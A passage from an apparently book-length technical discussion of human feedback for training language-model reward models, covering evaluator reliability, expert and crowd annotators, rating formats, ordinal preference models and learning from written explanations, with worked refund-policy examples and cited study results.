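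Experts can also be inconsistent. For *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used nine experts' scores for business proposals and asked experts to rescore some of them about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 25% had fallen by a point and 37.5% had risen by a point. Lin and colleagues do not say how many scores they collected the second time, and these percentages would fit as few as eight, so the exact figures mean little. After fine-tuning on a few of each expert's scores, a language model matched between 22% and 46% of that expert's other scores exactly, but the experts may not match their own earlier scores much more often.

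Adding the experts' own criteria did not help much either. When Lin and colleagues included each expert's written criteria in the information they edited into the model, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts. They point out that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. The checkers masters whom Samuel consulted had similar trouble putting their knowledge into words.

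Evaluators without special training can be much less consistent than this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or very similar content more than once. One person had rated the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these answers do not express preferences. A bare greeting gives people almost nothing to prefer, but they still have to enter a number.

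### When evaluators apply different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies that language models wrote to invented messages from people with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below 0.40, the level under which reliability is usually considered poor.

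The lowest value was for "boundaries", or how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C reported giving high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

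Both psychiatrists applied a clear rule, and C did so very consistently, so this is not noise. Averaging more ratings would make the result steadier but no more meaningful. By the usual formula for averages, 16 psychiatrists drawn from the same population would raise the intraclass correlation on boundaries to 0.6, which counts as good under the guidelines. But the average score would depend mainly on how many of the 16 shared C's rule.

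Three psychiatrists are a very small sample, and Jafari and colleagues chose them to differ in specialty and theoretical outlook, so a typical panel might agree more. The result shows that training and goodwill are not enough to produce a common standard. It also suggests a remedy for this factor. A and C would hardly ever disagree about whether a reply states that it comes from an AI. Somebody could decide once whether every reply should do so and write that into the instructions, instead of leaving the learner to infer it from a mixture of 2s and 4s.

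The obvious first step in finding out why reviewers disagree is to give them some of the same cases again. If their answers change, at least part of the disagreement is noise. If their answers stay the same, one can ask why. A reviewer who changes her mind when shown the cancellation rule had made an error. A reviewer who knows the rule and still thinks the company should have paid in full has a different standard, and more votes won't settle whether she is right.

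### Where expertise is the right qualification

Who should settle such a question depends on the evaluators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Evaluators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, such as whether a reply is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Or they may have authority, meaning their decision counts because of whom they represent, not because it is likely to be correct.

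Expertise is the right qualification when evaluators provide evidence about facts. A pharmacist can judge whether two drugs interact dangerously better than a random member of the public, or a thousand of them. For evidence about what people in general think, a representative sample is usually the best source, and experts may mislead if their tastes are unusual. Expertise does not give evaluators the authority to bind developers. Coyne argues that evaluators with this authority should be a random or representative selection of the population, and that the developers must have agreed to be bound by them.

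The refund example is mostly a matter of extension, because the company has a rule and a qualified reviewer is someone who knows it. Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT as a real case. The researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. That test is sensible for annotators who stand in for the designers, but it would make no sense for annotators meant to represent the public, because it would remove those who disagreed.

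Whether agreement is a good sign also depends on the evaluators' role. If they are judging a fact or applying a company's rule, disagreement means that somebody is wrong, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to find the likelier answer. If they represent a divided public, low agreement may accurately reflect that division, and recording only the majority's answer would hide a 60–40 split.

Coyne recommends separating the roles that a single score can mix, and the psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries are a good candidate for this. Psychiatrists can provide evidence about how people in a crisis respond to being told that they are talking to a machine, but their training does not settle whether an AI system should always tell them, because that depends partly on what society wants from such systems.

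### Estimating who is reliable

When a correct answer exists but nobody has recorded it, one can estimate the answers and the evaluators' reliability together. Dawid and Skene published the standard procedure for this in 1979. Suppose five reviewers have each decided whether eight guests should get a full (F) or half (H) refund.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
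| Ana | F | H | F | H | F | H | F | F |
| Ben | F | H | F | H | F | H | F | F |
| Carl | H | F | H | H | F | H | F | H |
| Dora | H | H | F | F | H | H | F | H |
| Eva | F | H | F | H | H | F | H | H |
| *Majority* | F | H | F | H | F | H | F | H |

The procedure starts from the majority's answers. Ana and Ben each match them in seven cases out of eight, and the other three reviewers each match them in five. The procedure then treats these shares as accuracies and works out the answers again. A vote from a reviewer who is right seven times in eight multiplies the odds of her answer by 7, while a vote from one who is right five times in eight multiplies them by only 5/3. In case 8, Ana's and Ben's votes multiply the odds of a full refund by 7 × 7 = 49, while the other three votes multiply the odds of a half refund by (5/3)³, or about 4.6. The odds are now more than 10 to 1 in favour of the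 full refund, so the procedure overturns the majority's answer.

The procedure then uses the new answers to estimate the accuracies again. Ana and Ben rise to 97%, and the other three fall to about 51%. After a few more rounds, Ana and Ben reach 100% and the other three reach 50%, so the votes of those three no longer count. Eight cases are far too few to show that anyone is infallible, so in practice one would want many more cases or a built-in assumption that nobody is perfect.

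The full version estimates a separate error rate for each correct answer. That matters if Dora, say, approves a full refund for nearly everybody, because her rare "half" then carries much more information than her "full".

However, the procedure rates evaluators only by their agreement. Ana and Ben were rated highest because they agreed with each other in all eight cases, while the others erred in different places. If Ana and Ben had both learned from the same outdated handbook, the table could look the same, and the procedure would rate them just as highly. It assumes that evaluators' errors are independent given the correct answer, and a shared bias violates that assumption. Including a few cases with known answers is a simple safeguard.

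### Evaluators who are reliable only on some topics

A single reliability figure for each person is often too crude, because someone who knows the refund rules may know nothing about damage claims. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) therefore let β depend on the comparison as well as the evaluator. They simulated four teachers, each reliable in a different range of situations, and used the teachers' comparisons to train two simulated systems, a walking figure and a cart that balances a pole.

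The walking figure ended with an average reward of 259 when the program picked a teacher at random for each comparison, and 890 when it always picked the teacher who was most reliable on that comparison. For the pole, the average rewards were 396 and 756, but the results varied so much over five runs that the size of this gain is uncertain.

Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's range, typically because the two options came from different kinds of situation. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid these by choosing pairs of similar options. This helped slightly with the walking figure, but with the pole it lowered the reward from 756 to 580, possibly because the learner gains little from comparing very similar options. Choosing similar pairs on which the reward models disagreed raised the reward to 794.

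These gains are roughly an upper limit, because the program was told how reliable each teacher was. With real people, it would have to estimate their reliability, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their first attempts suggested this would be difficult. A company could at least start with what it already knows, for example by sending damage claims to the people who handle them.

### Evaluators who are reliably wrong

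An evaluator whose votes are right 40% of the time is as informative as one whose votes are right 60% of the time, provided we know which is which, because reversing the first evaluator's votes makes them right 60% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues use this idea in a method that learns the reward model together with a number for each evaluator, which serves as β and may be negative. After each comparison, training changes this number in proportion to the difference between the replies' scores multiplied by the prediction error. The number rises for evaluators who keep choosing the higher-scoring reply, falls below zero for those who keep choosing the lower-scoring one, and tends to stay near zero for those who guess.

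Only the product of β and the score difference enters the formula, so reversing all the reward model's scores and the sign of every evaluator's β leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether most evaluators are right or most are wrong. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting all evaluators with equal weight and all score differences at zero, so that the larger camp determines which way the scores first move.

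In simulations with three reliable evaluators and one who systematically preferred the worse option, the method found the correct direction in all 200 runs. When those numbers were reversed, it found the wrong direction in all 200. When the scores started at large random values, the method succeeded in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable evaluators out of four.

Real evaluators who are consistently wrong about everything must be rare. The most likely are people who misread the form and think that 1 is the best score. A reviewer with an outdated handbook is wrong about one rule but right about most other things, so a single weight for that reviewer would stay positive and the errors would remain in the data. Simulated evaluators who reversed their answers only some of the time likewise received weights near or slightly above zero rather than negative ones.

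Reversing an evaluator's votes is also appropriate only when the question has a correct answer. If evaluators are meant to represent the public, someone who consistently disagrees with the majority holds a minority view, and reversing their votes would count them in favour of the opposite view.

### Filtering evaluators and routing cases

A simpler response to unreliable evaluators is to leave them out. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators more consistent than the median also rated prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points out of 100, so the inconsistent ones had biased the ratings toward permissiveness as well as adding noise.

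The filtered ratings are not necessarily better. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 will also give similar prompts similar ratings, because their ratings barely vary. Filtering for consistency may therefore favour severe raters over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether training a reward model on the filtered data would improve it. Airbnb's trial gives some reason for caution, since training on only the clearer preferences made the replies more helpful but their citations worse.

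One can send contested cases to an expert instead of discarding them. Suppose three crowdworkers vote on each case, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three agree in 52% of cases, and their shared answer is right 98.5% of the time. In the other 48%, the majority is right only 80% of the time. If an expert who is right 95% of the time decides just those cases, overall accuracy rises from 89.6% to 96.8%, slightly above the 95% the expert would reach by judging every case alone.

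Sending split votes to experts works only to the extent that disagreement identifies the cases that need an expert, and evaluators' errors are rarely independent. Jha found 2,885 MultiPref items on which the experts and the crowdworkers were each unanimous, and on about 265 of these the two groups chose opposite winners. A system that sent only split crowd votes to experts would have missed all 265. Selecting comparisons between models of similar quality would not have helped either. On the full data, Jha found that expert and crowd majorities differed about as often when one model was much better as when the two were close. A company that sends split votes to its experts should therefore also send them a random sample of unanimous votes, to detect biases that the crowd shares.

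Experts' time may be better spent testing a learner than training it. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label nearly 26,000 comments for $28, and classifiers trained on those labels did better than classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from crowdworkers. The researchers could establish this only because they had set aside 1,200 comments with several human labels each and had asked an expert to check a tenth of them.

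## Comparisons, categories and scores

After a company chooses its reviewers, it has to choose what kinds of answers they can give. It can ask whether a draft is right or wrong, which of two drafts is better, how much better it is, or what score a draft deserves. Hakimi and colleagues made their crowdworkers more consistent by changing the question. Changing the permitted answers can also make reviewers more consistent, and it determines how much of their opinion the learning system receives.

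### What each format records

Suppose a reviewer reads two draft replies to the guest whose host cancelled. One curtly offers a full refund, and the other politely offers half. She thinks the first is much better, but she would not send either.

| Format | Her answer | What the answer leaves out | Bits per answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | both wrong | one draft is much better | 1 |
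| Choice between two | the first | the size of the gap; neither is good enough | 1 |
| Choice with ties | the first | the same, but a close call could appear as a tie | 1.6 |
| Preference on seven levels | the first, much better | neither is good enough | 2.8 |
| Score from 1 to 7 | 3 and 1 | how strict she is | 2.8 |

A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A rating on a k-level scale carries at most log2(k) bits, and reaches that maximum only if the evaluator uses every level equally often and always for the same reason. A five-level rating can carry 2.3 bits, but the psychiatrist who gave nearly every reply a 2 for boundaries supplied at most about 0.55 bits per rating.

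Inconsistency lowers the figure further. If an evaluator reliably tells good replies from bad ones, but chooses at random between "good" and "very good" and between "bad" and "very bad", her four-level answers carry 1 bit, the same as "right" or "wrong" would. If half of all replies are good and an evaluator's verdicts are correct 80% of the time, each verdict carries only 0.28 bits. Raters as inconsistent as some of those Ghafouri and colleagues found would therefore convey far less than the 6.6 bits that a 100-point scale could carry.

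### Strict and lenient evaluators

Scores have a further problem, because evaluators may use the same numbers differently. A simple model treats evaluator k's score for output X as

score = a_k + b_k · q_X + noise

Here q_X is the quality of X, b_k is the evaluator's unit (how many points she gives for each step in quality), and a_k is an offset, which is low for strict evaluators and high for lenient ones.

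Suppose draft X has a quality of 6 and draft Y a quality of 4. Greta is strict, with an offset of −2 and a unit of 1. Finn is lenient and bunches his scores together, with an offset of 5 and a unit of 0.5. Leaving out noise, they would give these scores:

| | Draft X | Draft Y |
|---|---|---|
| Greta | 4 | 2 |
| Finn | 8 | 7 |

Suppose Greta and Finn both prefer draft X to draft Y, but Greta scores more strictly. If the company saves time by sending each draft to one reviewer, and Greta gives X a 4 while Finn gives Y a 7, then Y wins. The same can happen with averages over many drafts when strict reviewers see more of one system's output than another's.

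If one evaluator judges both drafts, subtracting the scores gives

difference = b_k · (q_X − q_Y) + noise

and the offset disappears. Tesauro's comparison network relied on a similar subtraction. The unit remains, so the same gap in quality is 2 points to Greta and 1 point to Finn. Asking only which draft is better removes the unit as well, since both differences are positive.

One can also try to correct the scores afterwards by subtracting each evaluator's average and dividing by the spread of her scores. This works if the evaluators saw outputs of similar quality. If Greta handles damage claims and the drafts for those really are worse, subtracting her average hides the difference in quality.

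Judges may use a scale differently even when each score has a written definition. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) describes a 2007 student paper competition whose judges received such definitions. One judge gave a paper's modelling an 8, meaning it was comparable to an average paper in three leading journals. Another gave it a 4, meaning it needed a major revision. The two scores are not enough to tell whether the second judge was strict or thought less of this paper. But the judges also ranked the papers they had read, and a 4 for a paper that a judge ranked near the top would suggest that the judge was strict.

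Sometimes the offset is what one wants to know. If neither of two replies mentioned that it came from an AI system, comparing them would have hidden the psychiatrists' disagreement about whether replies should include this.

A comparison also doesn't record how much better one draft is, although many comparisons together can recover the size of the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, evaluators choose the better draft 73% of the time when it scores 1 point higher and 95% of the time when it scores 3 points higher, so the gap can be estimated from the share of votes. This depends on evaluators making some errors. If they always chose the better draft, their votes would show the order of the drafts but not the distances between them.

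### When comparing is more accurate than scoring

Ordering two drafts by their scores can be less accurate than comparing them directly, because the order combines the errors in both scores. If the error in each score has a standard deviation equal to the gap between the drafts, an evaluator's scores put them in the right order 76% of the time. A direct comparison with a single error of that size is right 84% of the time. If both formats produced the same errors, scores would contain at least as much information as comparisons, since anyone can sort scores into an order.

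In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the formats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. For each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to enter numbers or to compare pairs. They then turned the numbers into orderings and counted the errors.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
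|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, though the difference was large only for circles and piano notes. The tagline and search result tasks had no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers.

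The times are for a whole task, and the comparison version presented the same questions in pairs, so workers may have given only about half as many answers. If so, one comparison took roughly as long as one score.

For three tasks, Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers at a time and compared the resulting order with the true one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.28 for comparisons and 0.13 for scores in the spelling task, and 0.51 for comparisons and 0.30 for scores in the piano-note task. The estimates of the quantities themselves were about equally accurate in both formats.

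For distances, comparisons appeared to do better than scores by a much larger margin, with a tau of 0.55 against 0.09, but this result is doubtful. A tau of 0.09 means that the combined scores put about 46% of pairs in the wrong order, which is hard to reconcile with individual workers getting only 20% wrong. An earlier version of the work, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), gave the scoring error for distances as 46% instead of 20%, with the same tau. The later version may have corrected the error rate without recalculating tau.

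The mathematical analysis assumes that errors are normally distributed and that judgements are spread evenly over the items or pairs. Under these assumptions, once there are enough judgements, the squared error of the estimates shrinks at the same rate in both formats as evaluators add more, so collecting more data does not change which format is better. Which format is better depends on the size of the errors in each and on how widely the items vary in quality.

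However, the theory does not show where the dividing line is. In the 2014 version, the upper limit on the error from comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower limit. Lee and Courtade have since improved the lower limits in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. The 2014 paper also recommends trying both formats on a few cases with known answers and measuring the errors, which is more useful for a practical decision.

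### What a grade adds to a choice

A reviewer who has read two drafts closely enough to choose between them usually has some idea of how far apart they are. Suppose she perceives the gap with a normally distributed error, but reports only a level. The table shows how much information about the true gap her answer keeps, compared with an exact report of what she perceived. A figure of 64% means that 100 answers carry as much information as 64 exact reports.

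| Permitted answers | Drafts equally good | One draft ahead by twice the standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Two (a plain choice) | 64% | 13% |
| Three (with a tie) | 81% | 31% |
| Five | 92% | 56% |

These figures are for boundaries between levels that work best when the drafts are equally good, and that she never moves. Grades help most when the drafts differ greatly in quality, because the outcome of a plain choice is then almost certain in advance.

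To use such answers, a learner needs a model of how people turn a perceived gap into a level. Statisticians have long used threshold models for ordered categories, and Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply one to reward models. Let s be the difference between the scores of replies A and B, r_A − r_B. A series of thresholds ζ_1 < ζ_2 < … divides the possible differences into one interval for each level, and the chance that an evaluator's answer is at level k or below is

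P(level ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ζ_k − s))

The probability of exactly level k is the probability of level k or lower minus the probability of level k − 1 or lower. With two levels and one threshold at zero, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the full-refund reply leads the half-refund reply by 1, as in the refund example. Evaluators would then call the full-refund reply

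- much worse 4.7% of the time;
- slightly worse 13.5% of the time;
- equal 19.5% of the time;
- slightly better 35.4% of the time;
- much better 26.9% of the time.

If the reward model overestimates the gap at 3 and the evaluator answers "slightly better", training pulls the gap down towards 1.25, the middle of that level's interval. In ordinary training, a plain "better" would have pushed the gap up further, because under the Bradley–Terry model training on a win always increases the winner's lead.

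The learner can estimate the thresholds from the data along with the rewards. But Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the learner already places every training example at the right level, scaling up all rewards and thresholds together always improves the fit, so the numbers grow without limit. They prevent this by adding a penalty for large thresholds.

### How finer labels can reduce noise

Another way to use a grade is to convert it to a number between 0 and 1 and train the reward model to predict that number as the probability that A is better. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is justified and requires that, for every pair of replies, the average label equal the share of the population that would prefer A.

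Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and evaluators' labels average 0.8 to match. With only the labels 0 and 1, evaluators must answer 1 (for A) in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.16. If they can also call a tie, which counts as 0.5, they could answer 1 in 60% of cases and tie in 40%, which lowers the variance to 0.06. If there is a label worth 0.8, they could all choose it, and the variance would be zero.

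Tossing a coin for each tie would turn the three-label answers into the two-label ones, so the two-label data are the three-label data with extra noise. Liu, Pan and colleagues express the benefit of the third label in terms of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that a model which does well in training will also do well on new cases. They prove that finer labels of this kind never increase the complexity and may reduce it. The benefit disappears with unlimited data, because the two sets of labels then have the same averages and lead to the same best model.

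The condition on averages is harder to meet than it sounds. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the reply. But the size of a difference doesn't determine how many people prefer the better reply. If two replies are identical except for one typing error, nearly everybody would prefer the clean one, yet most would call it only slightly better. If 95% of people prefer a reply and the annotators all record 75%, the reward model learns a reward gap of 1.1 instead of the correct 2.9, and more labels of the same kind would not fix the error.

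The experiments met the condition by design. The researchers treated the scores of a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the true preferences, and from them sampled two-, three- and five-level labels with the averages the condition requires. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons from a different source. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

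| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On new comparisons from the same source as the training data, the number of levels hardly mattered, with all results between 93% and 94%. The experiment shows what finer labels can do if people use them as the theory requires, but it does not show whether people use them that way.

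Developers often discard ties. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Llama 3's developers collected four strengths of preference, then merged the two strongest and discarded the rest. In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of training examples at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With 25% ties, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma and was unchanged for Llama. With 75% ties, it was 82.4% for Gemma and 77.5% for Llama, close to the results without ties. With only ties, both models did no better than guessing, because giving every reply the same score fits such data perfectly.

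These results suggest that ties are useful as part of a mixture. However, the set with 75% ties still contained 8,192 clear preferences, and the experiment did not include a model trained on those alone, so it is unclear how much the ties contributed.

### Tests with people's grades

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which human annotators had compared replies on a seven-level scale. They based the models on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B and tested each one on two similar benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, which gave twelve average results per method.

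The three comparison methods also use the grades, but with numbers fixed in advance. One requires a larger lead for stronger preferences. Another, from the HelpSteer2 project, multiplies the training signal by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. The third converts each grade to a fixed probability, such as 0.75.

The threshold model with symmetrical thresholds had the best average in seven of the twelve cases. Its mean accuracy over all twelve was 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for the multiplied signal, 69.1% for the required lead and 66.8% for the fixed probabilities. An advantage of about two points over the better alternatives is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers ran each setting with only one random seed and the best method varied between models.

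A comparison between using grades and ignoring them is more relevant to the choice of format. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2, the threshold model made 282 errors on RewardBench, 35% fewer than the 433 made with ordinary Bradley–Terry training. This result comes from one model and one dataset.

Afsharrad and colleagues put more weight on the severity of the errors. When the reward model preferred the wrong reply, it scored that reply higher by an average margin of 0.50 with thresholds and 3.83 without them. But the scale of a reward model is arbitrary, and the penalty on large thresholds also keeps the rewards small. Dividing all the scores of the model without thresholds by eight would have lowered its average margin to about 0.5 without changing any of its decisions. Showing that the errors were milder would require comparing these margins with those in correct decisions.

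The grades also seem to matter during training, not just afterwards. On 448 comparisons it had not trained on, the threshold model predicted the annotators' grade to within one level in 72.5% of cases. When the researchers trained reward models with the other methods and fitted thresholds to them later, the best of these did so in 48.7%.

In a further test, they moved labels by one level to imitate annotators who use the scale differently. Even when they did this to every label, accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They attribute this to the thresholds, which can adjust to a systematic shift. It is harder to correct for a single reviewer who writes "much better" where her colleagues write "slightly better", because the model fits one set of thresholds for all reviewers.

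### When scores and comparisons conflict

The offset-and-unit model assumes that a person judges the same quality whether she scores replies or compares them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both scores from 1 to 7 and comparisons that allowed "equal" for replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model, judged 42,000 pairs both ways, and people judged 500.

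| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tied scores | 57.4% | 40.8% |
| "Equal" in the comparison | 47.1% | 30.9% |
| Scores and comparison gave the same result | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Scores and comparison chose opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Many scores tied because GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most replies a 5 or a 6 on its seven-level scale.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the formats contradict each other in about 60% of cases. Most of these are mild conflicts, in which a pair tied in one format but not in the other. Agreement was still very low. Two unrelated formats with the same shares of ties and winners would have agreed by chance on 38% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's pairs and 33% of the human ones.

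The format may not be the main cause of the disagreement. To measure agreement between people, Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, and gave half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement within the comparison format was 62.7%. Applying the same half-point rule to the table of human scores and comparisons gives 63.1%, so people's scores matched comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched other people's. Since the replies all came from one weak model, many pairs were probably so close in quality that a second judgement in either format would have differed.

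Some of the disagreement appears to come from the format. In one example, annotators who compared two replies chose the dense one because the other was dull. Those who scored the replies separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. A reader with two replies can find one dull next to the other, while a reader with only one is more likely to check it against the request.

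The choice of format also affected the evaluation of trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Alpaca then wrote 64 replies to each of 553 new requests, and each reward model picked one reply per request. Human evaluators judged these picks against replies from an older OpenAI model. When the evaluators compared replies, the score-trained model's picks raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 points, and the comparison-trained model's picks raised it by 11.2. When they scored replies, the gains were 5.0 points with the score-trained model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained model.

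The last two figures are too close to show which is better. A developer who evaluated only with comparisons would have concluded that comparisons were twice as good for training, while one who evaluated only with scores would have seen no difference. Testing with both formats is safer, as is measuring something closer to the final use, such as whether a support agent sends the reply.

### Choosing a format

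If the company needs to know whether a draft is good enough to send, it needs verdicts or scores, because comparisons alone can't establish this. Reviewers also need to agree on what each level means. Written definitions did not produce a shared understanding in the paper competition, so it would be sensible to add example replies for each score and to check whether some reviewers are still stricter than others by having everyone judge some of the same replies. Recording whether agents use a reply, as Airbnb did, takes less work.

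To find the best of several drafts for the same guest, it is usually safer to have one reviewer compare them, because the reviewer's strictness affects every draft equally. This works best when the drafts differ only slightly and reviewers find them hard to score. The drawback is cost, since ten drafts need ten scores but form 45 pairs. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 to have GPT-3.5-Turbo score five replies to each of about 5,200 requests, and $600 to have it compare them. The comparisons cost more partly because the researchers asked about each pair in both orders.

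Evaluators do not need to compare every pair of items, but the choice of pairs affects accuracy. Shah and colleagues show that comparing each item only with its neighbours in a chain is inefficient because errors build up along the chain. In the worst case, the total squared error grows at least with the cube of the number of items. If evaluators instead compare every item with one common reference, it grows only with the square, the best possible rate. A company could therefore compare each new draft with the same standard reply, as long as that reply is not so good or so bad that the outcome is obvious.

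Whether to ask for grades as well as a choice depends on how much time grading takes and how consistently reviewers do it. By the earlier calculation, five levels keep 92% of the information about two equally good drafts, while a plain choice keeps 64%. Grading is therefore worthwhile if it lengthens the judgement by less than 44%, and it can take longer and still be worthwhile when the drafts are further apart. Reading the drafts probably takes most of the time anyway. If reviewers who see the same pairs again often change "slightly better" to "much better" but still prefer the same draft, the company should merge those two levels and keep only the record of which draft they preferred.

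## Named errors, explanations and fixes

A grade records how much better one draft is than another, but not why. Reviewers can also give the reason by naming the fault, marking the faulty words or writing a better reply. This takes longer than clicking a grade, so a company needs to know what the extra time gains.

### What each message rules out

Suppose a host cancels a booking that cost $400, and the drafting model writes to the guest, "We will refund $200 to your card within ten days." Only the amount is wrong. The table shows how four possible reviewer messages would narrow down the cause of the error.

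| Reviewer's message | Explanations still open |
|---|---|
| "Wrong" | the amount, the deadline or the method of payment is wrong |
| "The amount is wrong" | the draft applied the wrong rule, misread the price or left out a fee |
| "It should be $400" | guests get everything back when a host cancels; guests get everything back if they cancel early; the booking cost $800 and half is right |
| "It should be $400, because the host cancelled" | only the exceptions, such as a host who cancels because of a storm |

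The third message is enough to correct this reply, but a learner that received only the figure could still get the next reply wrong. It would have the right answer for this guest, but not the reason that shows which other guests should be treated the same way.

In the three-feature reward model from the refund example, one click raised all three weights by 0.5. If the reviewer names the host's cancellation as the reason, training can instead put the whole increase of 1.5 on the weight for full refunds after a host cancels. The probability in the corrected case is still 0.82. It rises to 0.82 instead of 0.73 for other host cancellations, and stays at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.62 for guests who cancelled themselves. Naming the reason prevents the unwanted increase for guest cancellations, provided the learner has a feature for who cancelled.

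Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built three learners on a similar principle. They broke teachers' free-form remarks down into positive and negative sentiment about features of the task, then used regression to infer what the teachers valued. All three learners improved with this feedback.

More specific feedback can reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. Suppose a reply contains four details, each with ten possible values, and the learner has no idea which values are right. If the reviewer answers only "right" or "wrong", the learner may need 10,000 attempts. If she also marks which details are wrong, the learner can change all of them at once and needs at most ten attempts. With n details, the maximum is 10^n attempts without the marks and still ten with them.

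*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves that learning from language feedback can be exponentially more efficient than learning from rewards alone in certain environments, and is never harder under suitable assumptions. The method relies on a component that checks whether a possible explanation fits the feedback, so these guarantees don't apply to a learner that misinterprets the feedback.

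Most learners have some idea of what went wrong, and the more accurate that idea is, the less they can gain from being told the cause. If a model already assigns the true cause a probability of 80%, naming the cause can raise that probability by at most 20 percentage points, compared with 70 for a model that starts at 30%.

### Repairing planted errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how useful different levels of feedback are. They took the answers of OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, such as programming, mathematics and logic problems, and had another model insert errors into those answers. Some errors swapped cause and effect, reversed a logical condition or replaced one name with another. Others removed a crucial detail, such as the part of a database command that limits a deletion to inactive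 users.

The model that planted each error also wrote three pieces of feedback, one stating that a problem existed, one identifying it, and one explaining how to fix it. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without feedback, and a stronger model checked whether the planted error was gone. Without feedback, the smaller model (Qwen3-8B) removed 49.2% of the errors and the larger one (Gemini 3 Flash) removed 86.3%.

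| Feedback | Smaller model: gain in points | As a share of the errors left | Larger model: gain in points | As a share of the errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A problem exists | 10.3 | 20% | 3.4 | 25% |
| What the problem is | 16.7 | 33% | 6.3 | 46% |
| How to fix it | 31.6 | 62% | 9.3 | 68% |

Each step towards the fix helped both models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the smaller model benefits more, and it did gain more percentage points. But the larger model had far fewer errors to repair, and feedback removed at least as large a share of them, so it seems to have used feedback at least as well.

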